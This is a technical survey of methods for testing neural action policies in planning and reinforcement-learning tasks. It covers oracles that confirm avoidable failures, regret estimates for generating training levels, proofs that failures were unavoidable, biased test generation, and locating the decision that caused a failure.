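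In Blocksworld, comparing states without search found nothing, and Lookahead clearly beat the combination. Eisenhut and colleagues do not explain why, but part of the reason may be that the blocks' positions depend closely on one another, so changing a single variable often produces an arrangement that makes no sense. Lookahead needs no comparable states, and its result suggests that the policy often did much better after one or two different actions. All the oracles together flagged 69.2 per cent of the Blocksworld states, so each missed many bugs. Since the combination accepts bounds from any source, a tester could add Lookahead to it, though this would require many more policy runs.

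The benefit of adding comparisons is clearest for the short greedy search, because Eisenhut and colleagues also ran it as an oracle of its own. With the same limit of 1,000 steps, the search flagged 64.0 per cent of states in Gripper when run alone and 84.0 per cent when combined with stored bounds. The share rose from 20.1 to 29.3 per cent in Transport, but only from 25.0 to 25.5 per cent in Storage.

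Stored bounds also have a speed advantage that results on the joint pool don't show. In Gripper, Satellite and VisitAll, bounds with a 1,000-step search found more bugs within the four hours than every other oracle except the combination. The combination started more slowly than the bounds alone but usually overtook them.

These figures come from only nine trained networks, one per domain, and another network for Satellite might make mistakes that are easier or harder to expose. The figures also count failures and detours together, so they don't show how many avoidable failures the dominance functions confirmed, even though those are the cases where a rough value of D is enough.

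### What the method needs

A program that computes a dominance function has to read the preconditions, effects and costs of every action. A simulator that only returns the next state is not enough, which rules out games such as Highway and LunarLander unless someone writes a planning model of them. Each variable must also have a finite list of values, but the height and speed of a lunar lander vary continuously.

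Even with a suitable model, D may be −∞ for most pairs of states. For example, a state with 70 units of fuel is at least as good as the same state with 50, but a dominance function generally gives no bound in the other direction, because some plans need more than 50 units. Tollund and colleagues developed a more detailed comparison, called qualified dominance, that identifies the plans from one state that the other can match. If each drive uses one unit, the state with 50 units can match every plan with up to 50 drives. They use this comparison to guide planners. If the policy delivers a parcel from the state with 70 units in 30 drives, a tester could use qualified dominance to conclude that failing from the state with 50 is avoidable. In this simple case, replaying the successful run from the second state would prove the same thing.

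The number of comparisons can also become a problem. Two hundred runs of 300 steps each pass through up to 60,000 states, which form about 1.8 billion pairs. Salerno Garmendia, Fišer and Torralba (2026), in *Finding a Dominating State in a Haystack*, reduce the number of comparisons for planners that use yes-or-no dominance. If a factor has no value that is at least as good as any other value of that factor, then neither of two states that differ in it can dominate the other. Their program therefore groups states that agree on all such factors and compares states only within a group. The bound-maintenance oracle could group its stored states the same way, using the factors in which D is −∞ for every two different values.

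Which of the two kinds of oracle does better also depends on the network under test. An ASNet is slow to run, which puts state-morphing at a disadvantage to stored bounds. With a faster network, state-morphing could try hundreds of changed states instead of ten and might find many more bugs. Eisenhut and colleagues expect that combining comparisons with search would still be an advantage, but they call this an informed guess.

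All these oracles assume that each action has exactly one outcome. Eisenhut and colleagues leave random outcomes to future work, which would first need a dominance function for probabilistic tasks. Sievers and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 by adding comparisons between policies, but their oracle is also for classical planning. *Dominance Pruning and Heuristics in Optimal Adversarial Non-Deterministic Planning* (Tollund and Torralba, 2026) comes closer because it allows actions with several outcomes, but it looks for policies with the lowest worst-case cost and does not test existing ones. A worst-case comparison would also help little on a road with random traffic. If an unlucky sequence of cars can make every policy crash, a policy that crashes in 10 per cent of runs has the same worst case as one that crashes in 60 per cent.

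## Comparing the policy with other policies

A dominance function requires a formal model of the task, and a search may run out of time before it finds a plan. A second policy can sometimes supply the better run instead. If it reaches the goal from a state where the tested policy fails, the failure was avoidable. If both reach the goal but the second policy's run has a lower cost, the tested policy's run was not optimal. The second policy can be worse overall, because it only has to do better from this one state.

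If nothing in the task is random, a single better run by another policy proves that the tested policy's failure was avoidable. Otherwise, the tester has to compare failure rates and use new runs to confirm that the best comparison policy fails less often than the tested one.

Another network with the same inputs can also be a fairer comparison than a search. The search may use information from the simulator that the tested policy does not receive, such as the position of the fallen tree beyond the hill.

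### Policies left over from training

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, so it produces a long series of intermediate policies before the final one. Sievers and colleagues use these as comparison policies, so they don't have to train new ones. They took them from an existing set of ASNets that included 240 intermediate policies. The policy under test was the one that did best when Eisenhut and colleagues tested the trained policies to choose among them.

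To see whether the policies had different strengths, Sievers and colleagues ran several of them on each task and kept the best plan. In Floortile, where robots paint tiles, the tested policy solved 22 of 60 tasks on its own, and a group of ten policies together solved 33. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, the number solved rose from 42 to 53 of 60. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into storage squares, it rose only from 7 to 8 of 43.

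Running the networks takes a lot of time, so the oracle keeps 20 comparison policies but tries at most five per test state. Sievers and colleagues chose the 20 mainly by how many separate validation tasks each one solved. They kept all 20 rather than only the best five because a policy with poor average performance may be the only one that works in some part of the state space.

For each comparison policy, the oracle counts the policy's runs (N) and the bugs those runs have exposed in the tested policy (B). It always tries the policy with the highest ratio B/N next. A policy that has exposed three bugs in four runs (0.75) is tried before one that has exposed two in five (0.4). Every policy starts with a ratio of 1, so untried policies are tried early.

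This rule can discard a useful policy. If a policy's first run exposes no bug, its ratio drops to 0, while any policy that has exposed a bug keeps a positive ratio. Once five policies have each exposed a bug, the oracle stops running any policy with a ratio of 0. A discarded policy's only run may have started in a dead end, where no policy could have exposed a bug.

### Combining parts of different runs

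A comparison policy that does no better from the test state may still do better from a later state on the tested policy's run. The extended version of the oracle therefore starts comparison runs along the way. As with the bound-maintenance oracle, a bug at any state on the run makes every earlier state on it a bug too. Suppose the tested policy takes an action of cost c that leads from state q to state t, and t is a bug. Then

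h*(q) ≤ c + h*(t) < c + V^π(t) = V^π(q)

The best plan from q costs no more than taking the policy's action to t and then following the best plan from t. Because t is a bug, the best plan from t has a lower cost than the policy's own run from t, so q is also a bug. Repeating the argument shows that every earlier state in the run, including the first, is a bug.

The oracle works backwards from the end of the run and starts a comparison run from each state with a probability of 30 per cent. When it finds a bug, it flags all the earlier states without further runs. Working backwards saves time if the tested policy reached the goal, because the policy's remaining cost is small near the end and the oracle stops a comparison run once that run's cost reaches the same amount. Even so, a 300-step run can require about 90 comparison runs if none of them exposes a bug.

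Combining parts of two runs can also prove a bug when neither run does so alone. In the parcel example with the truck in town D, the tested policy takes a detour to town A that costs 8, then delivers the parcel from there for 6, a total of 14. Suppose a comparison policy drives straight from D to A for 3 but then returns to D without loading, and repeats this forever. It never delivers the parcel, so comparing the two complete runs doesn't reveal the bug. But driving straight to A and then following the tested policy's run from there delivers the parcel at a cost of 3 + 6 = 9 instead of 14.

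The oracle finds such combinations by storing an achievable bound for every state that any policy visits, much as the bound-maintenance oracle does. The tested policy's run gives a bound of 6 for the state with the truck in A. The oracle passes this bound back along the comparison policy's run to get a bound of 9 for the test state. If no run has reached the goal, the oracle has no finite bound to pass back, so combining failed runs proves nothing.

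Sievers and colleagues also built a combined oracle that runs the dominance oracle first and compares policies only if the dominance oracle finds no bug. The dominance oracle is often faster because it needs no extra policy runs. The two oracles share stored bounds, so running a comparison policy can improve the bounds for states that no policy has visited.

### Results for the combined oracle

The experiments covered ten kinds of planning task, with up to 100 test states per task. The tested policy solved every test state in Ferry and Miconic. For the other eight, recall here means the share of unsolved test states that an oracle flags as bugs, counting only states that every oracle processed.

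| Domain | Unsolved states | Dominance with search | Policy comparison | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 675 | 48.1% | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Childsnack | 2,493 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 2.6% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Rovers | 1,956 | 99.4% | 44.1% | 99.2% |
| Satellite | 65 | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 3,076 | 73.2% | 6.1% | 73.2% |
| Spanner | 611 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
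| Transport | 282 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

The dominance oracle in this table also uses a 100-step search and Aras combined with hill climbing. In Blocksworld, comparing states by dominance alone confirmed only 5.3 per cent of the failures, so most of the 48.1 per cent depended on search.

Combining the methods helped most in Blocksworld, where they exposed largely different failures. Their separate detection rates add up to 83.5 per cent, more than the 75.0 per cent the combined oracle reached. A tester who ran both oracles separately might therefore have found as many bugs, and it is unclear how much the shared bounds contributed. Every Blocksworld state is solvable, so all the failures were avoidable, and the combined oracle still missed a quarter of them.

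Rovers is an exception to the combined oracle's lead. The dominance oracle confirmed 99.4 per cent of the failures there and the combined oracle 99.2 per cent, a difference of about four states. This is odd, because the combined oracle includes the dominance oracle. Sievers and colleagues do not explain the difference, but variation in timing or in what the searches happened to find could easily account for it.

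Policy comparison also found many cases where the tested policy reached the goal by a detour. In Blocksworld, it found a lower-cost run for 68.5 per cent of the states the tested policy had solved, compared with 33.4 per cent for the dominance oracle. Other policies from the same training set often had a better way to the goal, even though the tested policy was the preferred one in that set.

### When every policy fails

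Intermediate policies share an architecture and training tasks, so they can also share a weakness. If all of them fail from a state, the oracle gives no verdict, just as it would for a dead end.

In Sokoban, policy comparison confirmed 6.1 per cent of the 3,076 failures as avoidable, while the dominance oracle, with its searches, confirmed 73.2 per cent. Policy comparison therefore missed more than 2,000 avoidable failures. A tester with only the intermediate policies might have wrongly judged those failures unavoidable.

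The low figures for Childsnack and Spanner are harder to interpret. Most of the failures there may have been unavoidable, or all the methods may have missed the same bugs.

The comparison policies need not come from the same training process as the tested policy. They can be hand-written rules. In Blocksworld, a simple rule solves every task, so comparing against it would show that every failed run was avoidable. Testers of automated driving can similarly compare a system with alternative planners. A comparison policy from an unrelated source is less likely to share the tested policy's weaknesses, but someone has to build it.

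### Regret and impossible practice levels

Developers have a similar problem when a program generates a policy's training levels, such as mazes with walls in different places. If they reward the program for making the policy fail, the program can put the goal where nothing can reach it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward the program for regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return, so it is zero on an unsolvable level.

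Computing regret exactly requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second policy called the antagonist and uses its return as a substitute:

estimated regret = antagonist's return − policy's return

The level generator and the antagonist both receive more reward when the antagonist outscores the policy by a larger margin, and the policy receives more when the margin is smaller. On an unsolvable level, the antagonist and the policy both fail, so the generator gains nothing. If quick solutions score higher than slow ones, the generator does best with the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the policy does not, so the levels have to become harder as the policy improves.

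Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with an ordinary generator, which only tries to lower the policy's return. The generator could push against the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limit on its strength, the ordinary generator drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task solvable. Policies trained with PAIRED also reached the goal of an unseen, hand-designed labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained with the ordinary generator and zero for those trained on random levels.

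They also prove that minimising the largest regret can produce a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and successes are worth sufficiently more than failures. Suppose every success earns between 60 and 100 points and every failure between 0 and 10. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 50 there, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 40 on any level. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out any policy that fails on a solvable level.

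The proof requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure to exceed the spread within each group. Some common practice tasks do not meet this condition. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes in which reaching the goal earns between about 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that the policy trained by PAIRED minimises the largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist together respond to that policy as well as possible. They acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

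The antagonist is the comparison policy. Its true average return is achievable, so the estimated regret cannot exceed the real regret if the tester measures both policies' averages exactly. A positive difference confirms a bug, but a difference of zero may mean the level is impossible or the antagonist is too weak to solve it. In practice, PAIRED subtracts the policy's average return from the antagonist's best single run, which reduced noise in the generator's reward. In a random environment, the best run may only be the luckiest, so the estimate can be too high.

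### How well the estimates track regret

Many later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the policy's own record. One common estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the policy has achieved on a level and subtracts its current predicted return, averaged over the steps of a run. For example, a highest return of 1 and an average predicted return of 0.2 give a score of 0.8. Another estimate, positive value loss (PVL), measures how much better a run goes than predicted.

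In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on a simulated robot that navigates by laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the policy almost never solved to those it almost always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the policy's success rate, whereas true regret on solvable levels falls. PVL scores varied so much that levels the policy had mastered often ranked alongside the useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the policy's expectations are unreliable because the robot senses so little of its surroundings.

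The researchers then tried the failure rate, 1 − p, as a score, where p is the policy's success rate. If success earns 1 and failure 0, this equals the true regret on any solvable level. Training with this score worked well when they removed the unsolvable levels beforehand, but poorly otherwise, because the score favoured those levels.

Their own method scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that level, so levels the policy solves half the time score highest. The table compares the scores, ignoring any bonus for speed.

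| Level | True regret | Failure rate, 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsolvable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| solvable, but the policy never succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the policy succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| the policy always succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring levels by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate, avoids impossible levels by ignoring every level the policy never solves. This is sensible in training, since a policy learns little from levels where it never succeeds. It would be a poor way to look for bugs, because it also ignores the solvable levels with the highest regret.

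Mead and colleagues argue that both older estimates, PVL and MaxMC, favour levels that are too easy. PVL is high when a run goes better than expected, which is unusual on a hard level, and MaxMC needs at least one good run. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, identifies moments when a run was going well before it went wrong. Suppose the policy's chance of reaching the goal is 0.2 at the start of a maze, rises to 0.7 when it enters the right corridor, and falls to 0.1 after a wrong turn. If nothing in the maze is random, another policy could repeat the moves to the corridor and continue from there, so a success rate of 0.7 is achievable and the regret at the start is at least 0.5. The final score averages such estimates over the whole run.

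This bound is valid only if the chances are exact, but they are the network's estimates. An overconfident network could give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the policy has never solved, and call such levels "approximately unsolvable". As a result, the new estimate, like the older ones, cannot distinguish an impossible level from a solvable one that the policy has never solved.

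Policies trained on mazes that sometimes have a locked door were tested on eight hand-designed mazes where they had to fetch the key first. When a standard training method chose its levels with the new score, the policies solved 84 per cent of the test mazes on average. They solved 52 per cent when levels were chosen at random, but only 29 per cent with the regret estimate MaxMC and 3 per cent with PVL, so using a bad estimate of regret can be worse than using none.

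In Sokoban, however, selecting levels with MaxMC worked better than selecting them with the new score for the same training methods. Most randomly generated Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues suggest that the solvable ones are often hard enough that training needs less help finding difficult levels. Several of the hand-made test puzzles were not solved by any of their methods. Those puzzles presumably have solutions, but a rule based on past success would count them as approximately unsolvable.

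These experiments measure how well the trained policies perform, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the regret estimates are. *TRACED* (2025) addresses the estimation error directly by adding a term to PVL for how badly a model predicts the next state. It proves a tighter upper bound on the error, but the bound still includes a constant that the new term does not reduce, and the actual error on a given level need not shrink. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still calls errors in estimating regret a fundamental challenge, partly because a generator can treat bad luck as a useful weakness.

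In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare training methods on tasks that include driving and flying an aircraft without entering an unsafe state. Nothing in these tasks is random, so one safe run proves that a starting condition is survivable, while a failure may only reflect a weak policy. To compare the methods fairly, they count a condition as survivable if a policy from any method stays safe.

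Their own method gives the policy more practice on conditions that it has not yet survived. In all but one of the environments they compared, when only one method could handle a condition, it was almost always this one. Without it, the same pooling rule, applied to policies from eight other training methods, would have left those conditions out of the survivable set. In one driving task, for example, the car sometimes had to overtake through a narrow gap. A policy trained with one of the established methods crashed there, but the new policy got through.

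## Recognising situations in which no policy could succeed

All the oracles described so far confirm a bug by finding a better run or by proving that one exists. When an oracle finds neither, the failure may have been unavoidable, or the oracle may have missed a better run. To show that a failure was unavoidable, a tester needs an argument that every possible policy would have failed.

In a small deterministic task, the tester can search exhaustively. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* includes grids of up to 50 by 50 cells on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. If a search visits every position the agent can reach and never finds the goal, the lava must block every path to it. The paper's planner stops at a fixed depth, so it cannot prove this, although the method relies on the planner to tell agent errors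 from infeasible tasks.

### Proof by simplification

For larger tasks, the tester can first simplify the task into a relaxed problem. Every solution of the original task also solves the relaxed problem, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. A solvable relaxed problem doesn't prove that the original is solvable, because the simplification may allow extra solutions. Many optimistic bounds on plan cost come from relaxed problems. These bounds cannot confirm a bug without a known better plan, but an infinite bound proves that a state is a dead end.

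In a common simplification called the delete relaxation, facts that have become true stay true. After the truck in the parcel example drives from B to A, it is in both towns at once. Every plan for the original task still works, because actions and goals only require certain facts to be true, so extra facts cannot block a plan.

The heuristic hmax uses this relaxation to estimate the cost of reaching the goal. Facts that are true now cost 0. To produce any other fact, the program looks for the cheapest action that makes it true, counting the action's own cost plus the cost of its most expensive precondition. The value of the state is the cost of the most expensive goal fact. With the truck in B and the parcel in A, the calculation goes as follows:

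| Fact | How it becomes true | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| truck in B, parcel in A | true already | 0 |
| truck in A | drive from B | 2 |
| parcel on truck | load in A | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| truck in C | drive from A | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| parcel in C | unload in C | 6 + 1 = 7 |

hmax gives 7, while the best plan costs 8. Unloading requires the truck to be in C (6) and the parcel to be on the truck (3). hmax counts only the larger of these two values, so it leaves out the cost of loading.

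If a landslide closes every road to C, no action can make "truck in C" true. That fact then has an infinite cost, and so does "parcel in C". This proves that no policy could have delivered the parcel.

Now suppose the roads are open, but the truck has one unit of fuel and each drive uses one. It can fetch the parcel but not deliver it, so the state is a dead end. In the delete relaxation, the truck still has its unit of fuel after using it and can drive on to C. The value of hmax is therefore still 7, which doesn't show the tester that the state is a dead end.

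Spanner has dead ends of this kind. A worker who reaches the end of the one-way corridor with one single-use spanner cannot tighten two loose nuts. In the relaxation, a used spanner stays usable, so hmax does not detect the dead end. Counting does detect it, because the worker cannot finish with fewer usable spanners, in hand or still ahead, than loose nuts.

Another way to simplify a task is to drop some variables and keep the others exact. If the truck has fifty parcels to deliver, the tester can keep one parcel, the truck and its fuel gauge. This smaller task may have few enough states to search completely. Any plan that delivers all fifty parcels also delivers that one, so if the search shows that the one parcel can't arrive, the whole task is unsolvable. The method misses dead ends in which the fuel is enough to deliver any one parcel but not all fifty.

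### Certificates

A program that reports a dead end provides no plan that could be replayed to check its answer, so a mistake in the program could cause a bad decision to be classed as an unavoidable failure. An unsolvability certificate lets a second, simpler program check the result. One type of certificate describes a set of states that includes the test state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. Any run from the test state therefore stays inside the set and never reaches the goal.

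For the truck in B with one unit of fuel, the set can contain the test state and all states in which the tank is empty and the parcel is either in A or on the truck in A. Any drive from the test state empties the tank and leaves the parcel in A. The truck can then at most load and unload the parcel there, and neither action leads out of the set.

When hmax is infinite, the states that contain only facts with finite hmax values also form such a set. In harder cases, the set may be too large and irregular to describe briefly enough for a program to check.

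### When actions have several outcomes

In a random environment, the tester wants to know how low the failure probability can go. If the environment is small and the tester has a complete model of it, a program called a probabilistic model checker can compute P*(s), the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. Failure states have the value 1, and states in which the task has ended safely have the value 0. For every other state,

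P*(s) = min over actions a of Σ T(s, a)(s′) · P*(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a driver can brake or change lanes. Braking ends safely 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to a skid, from which even the best action crashes half the time. Changing lanes crashes 30 per cent of the time. Braking and then handling any skid as well as possible therefore crashes in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of runs, so P*(s) is 5 per cent. A policy that does this has no bug in this state, even though it sometimes crashes.

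The program usually starts with 0 for every state except the failure states and applies the equation repeatedly. The values can only rise towards P*, so a tester who stops early still has a lower bound on P*. If the value has reached 4 per cent and the policy fails in 5 per cent of runs, no other policy can improve on it by more than one percentage point.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, ignore probabilities and consider the worst case. They call a state safe if some policy starting from that state avoids a given unsafe condition whatever outcomes its actions have. A safe state is a bug if the tested policy can reach the unsafe condition from it. If the state is not safe, they count the failure as unavoidable.

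*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes an exact method that works backwards from the failure states. It marks an action as unsafe if any of its outcomes is unsafe, and a state as unsafe if all its actions are. Once there is nothing more to mark, every unmarked state is safe. Before then, every marked state is certain to be unsafe, but an unmarked state may be safe or unsafe.

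In the driving example, both actions can end in a crash, so the method marks the state as unsafe. If a policy changes lanes, the method would therefore count its crashes as unavoidable, even though the policy crashes six times as often as necessary. A worst-case proof shows that no policy can rule out failure, but not that the tested policy's failure rate was as low as possible.

This method's running time grows at most linearly with the number of possible transitions, but Schmalz and Jain consider it unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states to mark. Jain and colleagues instead search forwards from the test state with an algorithm called TarjanSafe, which tries one action at a time and backtracks when an action proves unsafe. It is fast if it finds a safe policy early. However, Schmalz and Jain constructed tasks with d layers and 2d + 2 states in which it has to follow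 2ᵈ paths. For example, 50 layers give 102 states and about 10¹⁵ paths. Their own algorithm avoids this exponential growth by starting from a given policy and changing it only where it discovers unsafe states.

Jain and colleagues tested much easier tasks, allowing each algorithm 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per state. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory, but the other algorithms classified nearly all states, safe or unsafe, in a fraction of a second. They also considered only policies that depart from the tested one at most once or twice in a run. Showing that none of these was safe usually took much less time, but it does not prove that the failure was unavoidable, because a policy that departs more often might be safe.

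### How many failures were unavoidable

For three planning tasks with dead ends, Steinmetz and colleagues wrote special procedures that decide exactly whether a state is solvable. They had already removed the dead ends they could detect with hmax.

| Task | Unsolved states per test pool | Share of these that were solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Floortile | about 185 | 4.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | about 131 | 1.1% |
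| Spanner | about 140 | 0% |
| Six tasks with undoable actions | about 45 to 116 | 100% |

A developer who counted all the Floortile failures left after filtering with hmax as defects would have been wrong about 95 per cent of them. Lookahead, a bug-confirming oracle that tries up to two actions before returning control to the policy, flagged 0.7 per cent of the unsolved states as bugs. It could not separate the bugs it missed, which were 3.9 per cent of all unsolved states, from the unavoidable failures, which were 95.4 per cent. Telling these two groups apart required the exact procedure.

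These shares depend on the policy and on how the testers generated the states. In the newer Floortile tests by Sievers and colleagues, at least 9.6 per cent of the failures were avoidable, more than twice the share in the earlier pools.

### How test generation changes the share

Steinmetz and colleagues used random walks that favoured states from which the policy took many steps to reach the goal. If the policy failed from a possible next state, the program proposed that state for the pool but steered the walk elsewhere to avoid filling the pool with neighbouring failures. This method finds many failures, but whether they are bugs depends on the task.

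A search for states in which the policy does badly also finds states in which every policy does badly. The preference for long runs raised the share of avoidable failures in the pool from 16.9 to 85.7 per cent in Satellite, where every state is solvable, but lowered it from 5.9 to 1.1 per cent in Matching Blocksworld, which has dead ends.

Following the policy part of the time can help, because a reasonably good policy avoids some hopeless situations that random actions lead to. Eniser and colleagues saw a clear benefit from this in LunarLander.

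Steinmetz and colleagues used a diversity filter that admitted a new state to the pool only if it contained a pair of variable values that no state already there had. The filter changed the share of avoidable failures little in most tasks, but it spread them over more separate regions of the state space. In Transport, the average number of regions rose from 1.1 to 5.7 per task. The filter did not help in Matching Blocksworld, where the share of avoidable failures fell from 4.8 to 1.1 per cent.

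Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, looked for better ways to guide the walks. Instead of only measuring how much the policy's run costs, they examined its shape. For each pair of states on the run, they took the cost of the run between them and subtracted one of three estimates:

| Bias | What it subtracts from the cost between the two states |
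|---|---|
| detour | estimated cost of the best way from the earlier state to the later one |
| loopiness | estimated cost of getting back from the later state to the earlier one |
| surface | estimated reduction in the distance to the goal |

A state's score is the largest result over all pairs of states on the run. If the policy's path between two states has cost 10 and the optimal path has cost 3, the detour score is at least 7. If the second state is 2 closer to the goal than the first, the surface score is at least 8. The estimates come from plans for the delete relaxation, so some apparent detours are only estimation errors.

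The researchers generated up to 100 states per task with each bias and then ran the same oracle, which combines stored bounds with search. The table shows the share of test states that the oracle flagged as bugs under the cost objective, for five of the twelve domains they tested with ASNet policies. Beluga is a simplified version of a logistics problem at Airbus.

| Domain | No bias | Cost of run | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
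|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | 35.9% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 44.4% | 41.1% |
| Woodworking | 55.6% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 88.5% | 75.9% |
| Satellite | 67.1% | 83.8% | 86.0% | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 15.1% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Floortile | 11.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

At least one new bias did better than both older methods in eight of the twelve domains, and in four of six domains with another type of neural policy. The improvement over using the cost of the run was often small. In Floortile and Matching Blocksworld, plain random walks did best. One likely reason is that when the biased walks find a state from which the policy fails, they always move to it, and in these domains such states are often dead ends.

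Eisenhut and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they replaced the estimates with exact distances on smaller sets of states. With the surface bias, the share of confirmed bugs rose from 3.9 to 31.4 per cent in Floortile and from 13.5 to 66.4 per cent in Matching Blocksworld. In Satellite, which has no dead ends, the share fell from 78.3 to 68.3 per cent, so greater precision alone does not explain the gains. Exact versions of the other two biases brought no such gains in Floortile or Matching Blocksworld. Only the surface bias computes each candidate state's distance to the goal, which is infinite for every dead end, so it can exclude them.

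Exact distances take too long to compute for routine use. In an earlier study, *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions*, Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues gave each method an hour per task. In Blocksworld, unbiased walks produced 100 states on average, and the surface bias with estimated distances produced about 40. With exact distances, the pool contained only the initial state.

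### Searching for novelty

Some test generators look for unfamiliar behaviour instead. *MDPFuzz* (2021) makes small random changes to starting states. It keeps a changed state if the policy earns less reward from it, or if the run passes through states unlike those in earlier runs. It judges the second condition, which it calls coverage, by fitting a statistical model to the states seen so far. *MDPFuzz* reports that all the changed starting states were solvable and all the crashes it found were avoidable.

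In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version that ignores coverage. After they fixed errors in the original code, the simpler version found more failures in three of the four original tasks. They then reimplemented both versions and ran 5,000 tests with each in seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, and 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, which involves avoiding collisions between aircraft. In six of the seven tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time computing coverage than testing the policy.

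This is good evidence against that measure of coverage as a way to find failures, but Mazouni and Gotlieb did not check which failures were avoidable. In Cart Pole, for example, a cart has to balance a pole, and a test fails if the pole tilts too far. If the pole starts out falling fast enough, no policy can keep it balanced. A generator that keeps starting states from which the policy earns less reward can keep such states too, so the method that finds the most failures may not find the most bugs.

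In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to counting failures, because many of them may be nearly identical crashes. Their method groups runs in which the policy behaved similarly and keeps the lowest-reward run from each group. It found more varied failures than MDPFuzz did. Within each group, it still favours starting states from which no policy could succeed, so someone has to check whether the failures were avoidable.

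### Three verdicts

A tester who combines both kinds of proof can sort failures into three groups:

| Verdict | Evidence | Example: 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| bug | a better run exists | 120 |
| unavoidable | no policy could have succeeded | 30 |
| undecided | neither proof | 50 |

In this example, at least 120 of the 200 failures were avoidable. If the 50 undecided failures were avoidable too, the total would be 170. The avoidable share is therefore between 60 and 85 per cent. These limits are certain if the proofs are correct, but they apply only to the failures in the test and do not show how often the policy would fail in use.

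Many studies of policy testing report only confirmed bugs, so the share of failures that were avoidable could be as high as 100 per cent. In the newer Floortile tests, for example, that share could be anywhere from 9.6 to 100 per cent. Testing more states would not narrow this range unless the oracles could decide a larger share of the failures. The tester should also report how many recognised dead ends the generator discarded, because the range covers only the remaining failures.

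Proofs of unavoidability can also help to compare policies. Suppose a second policy also fails 200 times, and the tester confirms 100 of its failures as bugs and proves 95 unavoidable. Between 100 and 105 of its failures were avoidable, compared with 120 to 170 for the first policy, so the second made fewer avoidable failures. Without the proofs, the ranges would be 100 to 200 for the second policy and 120 to 200 for the first, and the tester could not tell which did better.

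## Locating the bad decision and retraining the policy

A developer who has confirmed a bug may still not know which action to change, because the policy may make the mistake much later in the run. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a driving policy accelerates towards a wall, and the state 27 steps earlier, in which the car turned a corner, is then also a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues left fault localisation, their term for finding the decision responsible, to future work.

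### The point of no return

Suppose a truck drives along a line of squares and must not pass the end. At each step it speeds up by one, holds its speed or brakes by one, and then moves forward as many squares as its new speed. A truck at speed 4 that keeps braking moves 3, 2, 1 and then 0 squares, so it needs 6 free squares to stop. At speed v it needs v(v − 1)/2. Here is a run of five steps:

| State | Speed | Free squares ahead | Squares needed to stop | Failure still avoidable? | Policy's action |
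|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 12 | 1 | yes | speed up |
| s₁ | 3 | 9 | 3 | yes | speed up |
| s₂ | 4 | 5 | 6 | no | brake |
| s₃ | 3 | 2 | 3 | no | brake |
| s₄ | 2 | 0 | 1 | no | brake |
| s₅ | 1 | past the end | | failed | |

The bad decision is to speed up in s₁. The truck could still have stopped until then, but this action made failure unavoidable three steps before the truck left the line. A tester who blamed the last action would be blaming the policy for braking, which was the best it could do by then. Speeding up in s₀ was harmless in itself, because the truck could still have held its speed or braked in s₁.

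If nothing in the task is random, a run can cross the point where failure becomes unavoidable only once. A tester with an exact oracle can therefore find that point by repeatedly halving the run, which takes about nine checks for 300 steps. Partial oracles can still narrow it down. If one oracle finds a safe run from s₀ and another proves that failure is unavoidable from s₄, the bad decision is one of the four actions in between.

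Some failures have no point of no return, meaning no single action that makes success impossible. The delivery truck that drives back and forth between two towns without loading the parcel could still deliver it from every state it visits, but fails because it repeats itself. The point of no return is therefore a better fit for crashes and dead ends than for loops.

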